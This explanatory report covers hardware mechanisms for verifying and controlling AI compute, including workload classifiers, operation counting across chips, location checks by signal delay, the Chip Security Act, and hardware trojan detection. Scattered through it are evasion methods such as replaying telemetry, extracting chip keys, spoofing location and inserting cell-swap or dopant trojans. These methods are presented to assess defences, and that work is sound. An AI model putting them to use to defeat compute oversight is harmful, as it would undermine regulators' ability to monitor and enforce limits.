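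Automated scanning uses software to classify workloads, which keeps their details private. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine GPU models. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the most difficult disguised workloads, which were of kinds it had not seen before.

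These results assume that hardware prevents the operator from tampering with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp note that on current chips, software under the operator's control collects the readings and could replay old ones. They instead clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The operator's software cannot alter what the probe records, but a trained classifier still has to label the work. Such a classifier has no specification beyond its training examples, so it is unclear what proving it correct would mean.

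A monitor can also fail because of the examples it learned from, even when its code is correct. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor for an H200 that learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything different. With complete recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson then left some permitted work out of the recordings that the monitor learned from, but kept idle time in the separate recordings that set its alarm threshold. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A verifier can detect this particular failure by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off.

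A declared compute graph is more exact. The developer declares every operation and data transfer in a workload, and the processor checks that the declarations comply with the rule and match what the chip does. The developer can declare the whole workload in advance (a static declaration) or report each operation as it happens (a dynamic declaration).

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what static checks can do. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will output a trained model. Someone could take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then trains and outputs a small model. The new program outputs a trained model exactly when Q finishes, so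 the checker's answer would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads. The theorem does not rule out a checker for a restricted class of programs, or a cautious checker that rejects any program it cannot classify. A standard model that runs for a fixed number of steps is easy to declare in advance. But many large models use a "mixture of experts", where the content of the data determines which parts of the model process it, so a standard static graph cannot describe the data's route before the data arrives.

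A processor that logs the operations it performs doesn't have to predict what a program might do. The log is finite and contains only the branches the program took, so the processor can check whether a run has exceeded a limit by counting the logged operations. However, the processor logs each operation only when it happens, so it may have to stop a run partway through to enforce a rule.

The processor also has to check that the log is accurate. It could recompute randomly chosen pieces of the work and compare the results. If each false entry had a 1 in 192 chance of being rechecked, someone who falsified 1,000 entries would escape detection with probability (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The check works only if the operator cannot predict which entries the processor will recompute.

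Another difficulty is the size of the log. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each AI chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of descriptions per second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second. The guarantee processors would have to analyse the graph jointly, so more code would have to be correct. Even so, they consider dynamic logging the most valuable target for ambitious research, and estimate that the description language and checking system would take about 20 person-years.

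With a restricted framework, developers could use the chips only through a library of approved functions. If no function performs a forbidden operation, developers have no way to request it. Unlike a missing wire, this limit depends on software, so a bug that lets developers run their own instructions would remove it. Petrie and Aarne warn that adapting existing tools such as PyTorch could introduce vulnerabilities, because those tools were not designed to be secure in this way.

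Chip designers could try to build a similar restriction into hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a chip with only the instructions needed for inference, mainly to prevent model theft. If the chip could not train a model, the ban on training would be a design guarantee. But the backward pass in training uses the same kind of multiplication as inference, so removing other instructions might not make training impossible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that chips could enforce training or inference modes unless someone authorises a change, but they acknowledge that firmware controls would not be perfectly secure.

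### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne work out in detail one check, which counts the floating-point operations that many chips perform to train a model together. If each chip kept a single running tally and added the tally of any data it received, the total would count some work twice, because chips constantly send results back and forth.

Their solution is for each interlock to keep a log with a separate entry for every source of computation:

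1. The operator turns each AI chip off and on again, which clears any stored data.
2. The interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its own entry to zero. This entry rises as its AI chip computes.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its entire log as a prefix.
4. When data arrives, the receiving interlock reads the prefix. It adds any sources that are missing from its own log, and for each source that appears in both, it keeps the larger number.

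If L(s) is the receiver's entry for source s and P(s) is the entry in the prefix, the update is:

L(s) ← max(L(s), P(s)).

The total for a piece of data is the sum of all the entries. Petrie and Aarne give an example with two chips, here called A and B:

| Event | Single running tally | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| A sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more | B: 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
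| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |

The single tally shows 5,000 operations, but the chips performed only 3,000, the sum of the separate entries. Taking the maximum works because a source's count never falls, so the larger number is always the more recent one. Receiving the same log twice does not change the counts.

The logs are fairly small. An entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log with a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes. An H100 could send this over its 128-gigabyte-per-second network connection in about a quarter of a millisecond.

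The total is the amount of computation that could have influenced the data, which may differ from the amount that did. If a chip sends one irrelevant message, the receiver adds the sender's whole history to its log. The method can also miss work that a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic data.

Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem, because it might contain the results of an earlier training run. Petrie and Aarne suggest logging a hash of all such data. An auditor could certify its origin, or the system could accept only data whose hash someone had recorded months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits, which gives 30 months.)

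The final count is true only if all of the following hold:

- **Local counts:** Each interlock has an accurate figure for its own chip. It might take this from performance counters, the chip's instructions or an estimate based on power use.
- **Coverage:** No data can reach or leave a chip without passing through an interlock.
- **Clean start:** Switching the chip off really does erase the results of earlier work.
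- **Unique session numbers:** If two chips shared a number, the receiver would keep the larger count and lose the smaller one.
- **Merging:** The code reads prefixes safely, takes the maximum correctly and never drops an entry.
- **Timing:** A chip may keep computing after its interlock has sent the prefix but before all the data has left. The prefix has to include an allowance for this extra work, and the interlock has to stop the transfer if the chip exceeds it.
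- **Authentic messages:** Nobody can alter a prefix on its way or sign a false one with a stolen key.
- **Outside data:** The auditors' certificates are honest, or the delay is long enough.
- **Approved code:** Every interlock and guarantee processor is running the program that the verifier expects.

Hardware alone can secure the coverage condition, and it can help with the clean start and protecting keys. Most of the other properties depend on correct software. A mistake in a single device could affect the whole cluster, because every other device relies on the logs it sends.

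### What each control depends on

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy includes 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some, such as export controls and identity checks on cloud customers, do not involve the chip. Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and finds that those most needed for verifying treaties are among the least mature. The ratings date from April 2026, when Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari have since done so, with the mixed results described above.

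The taxonomy sorts mechanisms by purpose and readiness, while the table below sorts them by what they depend on. Only the factory-set bandwidth cap and the embedded off-switch can enforce their limits without updatable code, and neither checks what a computation is for. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that location checks based on signal delays could run purely in software.

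| Control | Physical structure | Fixed logic | Updatable code | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap set at the factory | Slow or missing links | None needed | None needed | Speculative |
| Embedded off-switch | Blocks on every route through the chip | Signature check, usage counter, random number generator | Only to pass messages, which the blocks do not trust | Needs research |
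| Firmware licensing | Write-once memory for used licences | Start of secure boot | Licence check, meter, stop command | Needs research |
| Existing operation counters | None specific | Counting circuits | Interface that reads and reports the counts | Needs research |
| FlexHEG operation count | Interlock as the only data path, secure enclosure | Root of trust, encryption circuits | Local count, log merging, certificates | Needs research |
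| Memory snapshots as proof of training | Protected storage for hashes | Optional hashing circuit | Snapshot timing, software that replays the training | Needs research |
| Classifier using chip readings | Sensors on the chip | Counters | Collection of readings, classifier | Deployable if operators cooperate, otherwise near-term |
| Classifier using a power probe | Probe outside the operator's control | Signal converter | Classifier | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
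| Attestation of workloads | Identity key in fuses | Start of secure boot, key protection | Firmware, host software, the workload itself | Needs research |
| Location check by signal delay | Speed of light, positions of trusted servers | Key protection, in stronger versions | Reply to the server, distance calculation | Near-term in software, needs research in hardware |

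## How do the two kinds of guarantee combine in location verification?

A location check based on signal delay relies partly on the speed of light, a limit that no program can get around. The rest of the check depends on a secret key, the firmware that uses the key, and a network of trusted servers.

GPS would be more precise. IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank) puts its accuracy at 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based checks. But with GPS the chip calculates and reports its own position, and someone with about $200 of equipment can fake the satellite signals. The real signals may also fail to reach chips inside a data centre. Methods that use nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers also rely on insecure infrastructure, and they typically need an antenna on the chip.

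### Timing the reply

In a delay-based check, a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, measures how long a chip takes to answer:

1. The landmark generates a random number as a challenge, records the time and sends the challenge to the chip.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
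4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at no more than v kilometres per second, the distance d between the landmark and the responder satisfies:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2.

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the responder within about 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, which gives a limit of about 1,000 km.

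An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The only way to make the chip seem closer is to send the answer before the challenge arrives, so the challenge has to be unpredictable. The check can therefore prove that a responder is near a landmark, but not that it is far away.

The time a reply takes to reach a landmark is enough to rule out a forbidden country. Kuala Lumpur, for example, is almost 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, and further from the Chinese mainland. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply within 12 milliseconds, the responder is at most 1,800 km away, so it can't be in either place. The check is harder near a border. For a data centre 150 km from China, the landmark would have to be very close and receive the reply within one millisecond.

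If an operator delays the replies, this expands the area where the chip might be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that this area could cover the whole globe, which would itself be a reason for regulators to investigate.

How far the result relies on physics alone depends on the signal speed that the verifier assumes. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which moves at 300,000 km per second. The lower figure for fibre assumes that the operator has no faster route, but radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum. A verifier could shrink the circle further by allowing for the usual congestion and detours on the internet, but IAPS warns that an adversary could avoid these by using dark fibre (spare cable that carries no other traffic), making the chip appear closer than it is. A bound based on the speed of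 light in a vacuum prevents this, but it gives the least precise location.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the responder must be inside every landmark's circle. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes storing these measurements in a certificate, so a verifier can reject any claimed location outside the overlap. In its test, one of 169 responding machines had a round trip of less than a millisecond even though its registered location was far away. That location was wrong, and the method discarded the machine because it conflicted with the others. A landmark's circle is useful only if the landmark is where the verifier thinks it is.

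### The key behind the reply

Timing shows how near the responder is, but not which device it is. Suppose an operator copies the secret key from a chip in Malaysia to an ordinary computer, then ships the chip to China and leaves the computer in Malaysia. The computer's replies would arrive on time and carry valid signatures. If the operator couldn't copy the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to China and wait for the chip to sign it, so its replies would arrive late.

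The physical limit therefore applies to whatever device holds the key. To conclude that a particular chip is nearby, the verifier has to rely on several other things:

| Claim | What has to be true | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The responder is within a certain distance | No signal travels faster than light | Physics |
| The reply is fresh | Nobody can predict the challenge | The landmark's random number generator |
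| The responder is a genuine chip | The secret key has never left the chip | Physical protection of the key, and firmware that does not leak it |
| It is the chip that the exporter sold | The public key on file belongs to that chip | The manufacturer's records |
| The circle is in the right place and is the right size | The landmark's position and timing are accurate | Whoever runs the landmarks |

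Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and hard to remove from the chip. But Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that Nvidia did not design the security features around the key to resist advanced physical attacks. They suggest that an attacker could extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope.

Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat this attack on every chip. Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. If a laboratory needed one day to extract each key, a shipment of 10,000 would take about 27 years. A firmware flaw that leaked the keys could make this work unnecessary for the whole shipment.

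The physical barrier is therefore only as useful as the code that handles the key. Location checks would probably require changes to this code. AI Frontiers reports that the chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, did not expect this to be much work.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

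Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its manufacturing differences, so that there is no stored key to steal. Before each chip is sold, the manufacturer or a regulator would run a test program on it and record the results. Later, a landmark would have the chip run the program again, compare the new result with the record, and time the reply.

The test program makes the chip's main processing units all repeatedly add one to a shared counter at the same time, and each unit records the numbers it finds there. The units reach the counter in an order that varies from chip to chip, and the recorded numbers form the fingerprint. The landmark also sends a seed, a number that determines which thread in each unit takes part in each round and how long it waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an operator can't answer with an old one.

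Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of each set of ten runs as the record and the other two as later checks. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the closer match from two runs raised accuracy to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent. Accuracy at the bottom of that range would still produce 1,500 mistakes in a check of 100,000 chips. They have not yet tested whether fingerprints remain stable after transport, over a chip's lifetime or at different temperatures.

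If regulators wanted to check a chip every day for five years without reusing a seed, they would need 1,826 seeds. With eight runs per seed, registering the chip would take almost 12 hours.

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a more serious problem. Light could travel to the Moon and back in that time, so the verifier has to subtract the expected running time before calculating a distance. An operator who made the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, about the time light needs to go from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing and back. Tee and Happel name overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) and optimising the program as ways to gain time.

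Using the key for timing and the fingerprint for identity wouldn't solve this problem. A computer with a stolen key could answer the timed challenge in Malaysia, while the real chip produced the fingerprint in China. The short delay in sending the fingerprint back could be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in the run time of a 2.9-second program.

A fingerprint has an advantage over a key because the chip stores no secret that a firmware flaw could leak. But its security depends on nobody being able to simulate the chip quickly enough, and Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of the chip's internals. They suggest creating many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had defeated all the known ones would still risk facing a new one.

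### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring the temperature, power use and errors of chips across a company's data centres. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software could also use signal delays to indicate which country a chip was in.

A year later, on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. NVIDIA said customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. More than 100,000 data-centre chips were already using the tool. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*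 (2026) points out that NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the chips covered, or explain what would happen to companies that refused.

Fleet Intelligence uses an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server, to collect readings and send them to Nvidia's cloud service. Either daily or on demand, the agent also requests a signed report of the chip's firmware, and another Nvidia service compares the report with the expected values. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips but offers these signed reports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This leaves out the H100, a Hopper chip, although its hardware can produce signed reports.

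The agent is open source and read-only, so it does not change the server's settings. A customer can read the source code, build the program from it and confirm which data it collects and where it sends them. The customer can also save a sample of the output and inspect it. These checks provide good evidence about the agent, but the agent gets its readings from firmware that is mostly closed. The customer can't tell from the agent's source code whether those readings are accurate or what else the firmware does.

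Regulators learn less than customers do from the agent's source code, because a dishonest operator could run a modified agent that sends false readings. The modified agent could not forge the chip's signature. But a signed report stays valid wherever it is sent, so it gives no evidence of the chip's location unless a landmark also times the reply. NVIDIA's product description explains the signed reports in detail but does not describe a timed check.

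### Costs and benefits

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system to detect smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. For a system that could locate chips anywhere in the world, Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. At that rate, $1 million would pay for about 13 landmarks for three years. Regulators might save money by renting existing cloud servers, as the developers of a demonstration on H100s did.

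CSET reached a more cautious conclusion in September 2026. It expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the researchers had judged five groups of methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria.

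The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections never detected more smuggled chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This strongly favours delay-based checks over inspections, but it does not show that the checks are worth their cost. The benefit depends on how much smuggling they deter, which Feldgoise considers unknowable. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but researchers can only guess how much smuggling remains undetected.

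CSET recommends delay-based checks mainly to generate leads for inspectors to follow up in person. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the checks' accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip. For example, a Chinese company could rent computing time on a chip in Malaysia, and the chip would pass every location check.

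CSET also wants a certified third party to run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence lacks this separation. Nvidia makes the chips, supplies the firmware and checks the signed reports, so a regulator using the system would be relying on Nvidia for all three.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect smuggling, but not necessarily a location check on the chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 proposal to add the Act to the annual defence bill, defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include on-site audits, confirmation from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and delay-based checks using landmarks. The Commerce Department would choose among these options and could vary the requirements by region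 and company.

The amendment would give the department one year to require such a mechanism on exported AI chips. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that involve physical changes to hardware. The department could still require delay-based checks, which existing hardware can support, but leaving out physical changes makes the law less likely to lead to better physical protection for the keys, at least at first. Within two years, the department would also have to study stronger mechanisms and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale.

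Congress has weakened the proposal over time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original version of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first requirement, and calculates that stronger mechanisms might now take about four years to become mandatory. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text requires it only as far as the Commerce Department's recommendations support it. The June text also makes it optional for the department to demand reports when a check fails, and lets it waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness.

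The bill has nevertheless gained support. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that the House could vote on that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The defence bill includes language from the Chip Security Act and two other export-control proposals, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

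The chip industry has opposed the Chip Security Act. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their technical feasibility, according to Transformer. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had said of the idea in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

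Foster's account is second-hand, but public evidence supports it. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks, points out that Nvidia had already called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes exist on H100s. The industry's claim that the technology may be infeasible is therefore weak if it refers to sending and timing signals. Calling the technology "untested" is fairer, because the prototypes do not show how well the keys and firmware would withstand a determined smuggler.

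## How can a verifier check the hardware design?

A design guarantee holds for a chip only if the chip matches the design that someone examined. A change at any step between the design and the installed chip can invalidate earlier checks. Engineers first write the chip's logic in hardware description code. Software turns this code into a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections) and then into a layout, which fixes the shape and position of every transistor and wire. A foundry (a factory that makes chips for outside designers) manufactures the chip from the layout, and someone installs it in a server.

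At each step a verifier looks for honest mistakes and for hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a chip. Many trojans have a trigger, which is activated by a rare condition and turns on a payload that does the harm, such as leaking a key or accepting a forged licence. Ordinary testing rarely activates the trigger. If the trigger responds to only one 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers per second will need about 585 years to try them all.

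### Auditing the code

An auditor with the hardware description code can check many structural claims by tracing connections, for instance by listing everything that connects to an AI chip's inputs and outputs. Checking claims about behaviour requires formal verification or extensive, careful reading of the code.

Chip companies have strong reasons to refuse such an audit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, points out that firms such as Nvidia and the foundry TSMC keep their lead partly through trade secrets. A joint inspection could reveal these secrets, and the firms' home governments would see that as both an economic and a military risk.

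FlexHEG's developers would therefore publish only the design of the guarantee processor, which is small and contains few commercial secrets. Spreading its circuits throughout the AI chip would make them harder for an attacker to disable but also harder for an auditor to check. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping them in dedicated blocks with open designs.

Software can help search a netlist for trojans. In a recent contest, competitors received netlists made from hardware description code, some with trojans, and had to find the trojans without a clean chip for comparison. The conversion from code to netlist merges and rearranges logic, so the same trojan can take many forms. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) presents a method, LoRD, that achieved near-perfect scores on the contest's hidden test cases, including netlists with no trojan.

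This is a good result on the contest's trojans, but a state could test its own trojan against every published detector before using it. Researchers can also overestimate how well their detectors work. Trust-Hub, a standard collection of test circuits, contains several infected versions of the same design. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) warns that if researchers divide the gates at random between training and test data, the same circuit appears in both. A detector may then score well because it was trained on the same circuit.

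The size of AI chips is another obstacle. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, write that existing methods are impractical for chips with hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates. An H100 would have about 20 billion gates if all its transistors formed four-transistor gates. They propose a method that represents the whole chip as a network of simple gates, so the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of connections.

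### From code to layout

Designers already use software to confirm that a layout matches its netlist, and a verifier could repeat this check. The verifier could also record a hash of the approved layout file, which would reveal any change made to the file before it reaches the foundry. But the foundry adjusts the shapes in the file before it makes the masks, the stencils used to print each layer of the chip. So the masks differ from the approved layout even when the foundry is honest, and a small malicious change could go unnoticed among the legitimate ones.

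Designers can try to leave the foundry fewer opportunities to insert trojans, for example by filling empty areas where extra circuits would fit. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise with layouts for a 7 nm process. (The number refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors.) Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to secure the layouts, while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the experts could exploit.

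### Photographing the chip

To check the foundry's work, a verifier can strip a finished chip layer by layer, photograph it with a scanning electron microscope and compare the images with the layout, but this destroys the chip.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports a 2023 test on chips made with four manufacturing processes, from 90 nm to 28 nm. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they made 40 changes to the design files and looked for mismatches between the files and the chips. They found 37 of the changes but also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard blocks from which designers build logic. The three changes they missed were all on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

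The researchers hoped that better images would solve this problem. To test this, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They identified each type of cell by the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and combined many images of each type to remove noise. Their method missed none of the original changes. But in the 28 nm process, five pairs of cells with different functions had matching patterns of vias. Most of the closest matches were between cells with opposite functions, such as one that passes on a signal and one that inverts it.

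A few such swaps can defeat a processor's security. Dorschel and colleagues produced a 28 nm layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and replaced two cells with their opposites. The altered design gave every program the highest privilege level, which would let an attacker bypass secure boot and read secret keys. They did not manufacture the altered chip, but they had microscope images of nearly all the cells it would contain, and the swap would not be visible in those images.

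Designers can defend against this attack by listing the ambiguous pairs in advance and leaving them out of the design. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on chip area or performance. A guarantee processor could follow this rule, and an auditor could check from the layout that it does.

A foundry could also make changes that ordinary images do not show. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. A foundry could, for instance, fix a gate's output at one value by altering the dopants in a few transistors, without changing any wire or outline. One worrying target is the random number generator in an off-switch, because the off-switch's challenges must not repeat.

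Dopant trojans may be easier to detect than Cankaya suggests. Cankaya calls them nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope, but Dorschel and colleagues note that some techniques make dopants visible, although good images of an entire chip would be expensive and difficult to obtain. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) likewise considered detection possible in theory but extremely difficult for large, modern designs. If the main obstacle is the area to be scanned, a small guarantee processor should be much easier to check than an AI chip. But Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything.

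Electrical tests alone cannot fill this gap. Many chips have a built-in self-test that compresses the results of its checks into a short signature. The 2015 paper explains that an attacker can design a trojan so that the altered circuit still produces the expected signature. The foundry could also sabotage any circuit added to detect trojans.

### Imaging without destruction

X-rays can show a chip's internal structure without destroying it, but high-resolution images have covered only tiny regions. *Nothing can hide from ptychographic X ray laminography* (2022) describes 3D images from 2017 that show the copper wiring in an Intel Pentium processor. The early method required cutting a pillar 11 micrometres wide out of the chip, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*. A later version could examine a small region of a rotating chip using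 X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. By 2024 the technique had reached a resolution of 4 nm, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024).

Speed is now a bigger problem than resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that needs no synchrotron. It scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, and similar images might have taken less than two. With an older detector, the same machine had needed about 240 hours. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so if its circuits were 10 micrometres deep, a full scan would cover about 8.1 billion cubic micrometres. At two hours per 1,200 cubic micrometres, one machine would take about 1,500 years, and it would also have to resolve much smaller features.

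These figures are consistent with Harack and colleagues' conclusion that no known technique can image a leading-edge chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. They add that no known method can prove two chips are identical. A verifier who destroys one chip to inspect it and finds nothing wrong therefore can't be certain that the next chip is also sound.

Some structural claims are much easier to check. Commercial X-ray machines can typically resolve details as small as 0.3 to 1 micrometre, and the solder bumps that connect a chip to its package are tens of micrometres wide. An inspector could probably use such a machine to confirm that a chip's fast links have no connection to the outside. If the factory had instead disabled the links with a setting, the chip would look the same under X-ray as an unrestricted one.

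### How many chips to destroy

For anything that requires a microscope, the verifier has to destroy a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction f of a large stock, and the verifier destroys n chips chosen at random. If inspection always recognises an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the attacker has altered 1 per cent of the chips, destroying 300 gives the verifier about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. If the attacker has altered only one chip in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the verifier would then have to destroy about 300,000 chips from a much larger stock, or 95,000 from a stock of exactly 100,000.

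Imperfect inspection lowers these figures. If the microscope reveals the change in only half of the altered chips examined, the chance of detection in the 1 per cent case falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If the change is invisible to the microscope, destroying more chips doesn't help.

If a foundry used one altered mask for every chip, the verifier could discover the alteration by examining a single chip. But *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could use a separate mask to put a trojan in only a small part of a batch. How much sampling helps therefore depends on how many altered chips the attacker needs, as Harack and colleagues also note. The table applies this to the controls discussed so far.

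| Attacker's aim | Altered chips needed | Value of sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Train a large model on chips that ignore licences or bandwidth caps | Thousands | High |
| Hide a large share of a data centre's computation from its usage counters | Thousands | High |
| Disable most of a rival's AI chips on a signal | Most of the rival's stock | High |
| Steal a model from inside a protected group of chips | Possibly one | Low |
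| Remove the history from data in a flexHEG operation count | Possibly one | Low |

For example, an operator with a million chips would have to alter 1 per cent of them to run 10,000 without licences. But in the flexHEG count, one altered device could pass on a partly trained model with an empty log, and the rest of the cluster would treat the model as new.

A verifier can deter a covert adversary without being certain to catch it. Under a rule Cankaya takes from cryptography, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95 per cent, but more than 300 times as large if the chance is 0.3 per cent.

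### Protecting the installed chip

Sampling doesn't detect tampering after a chip has been installed. An operator could open a server and add a wire, or swap an approved chip for an altered one. FlexHEG's sealed enclosure is meant to prevent this.

Against a covert adversary, the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can see whether anyone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they would struggle to do so unnoticed across much of a data centre.

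An overt adversary doesn't mind leaving evidence, so the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive: it must detect an intrusion and disable the chip. One design embeds a fine conductive mesh in the walls and constantly measures its electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through the mesh. Other sensors could detect radiation, lasers and sudden changes in temperature or voltage. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power is off.

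When the sensors detect an attack, capacitors could destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. Designers could add these capacitors to existing products. Scattering thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and triggering them all would be more thorough, but the chip's maker would have to build them in from the start.

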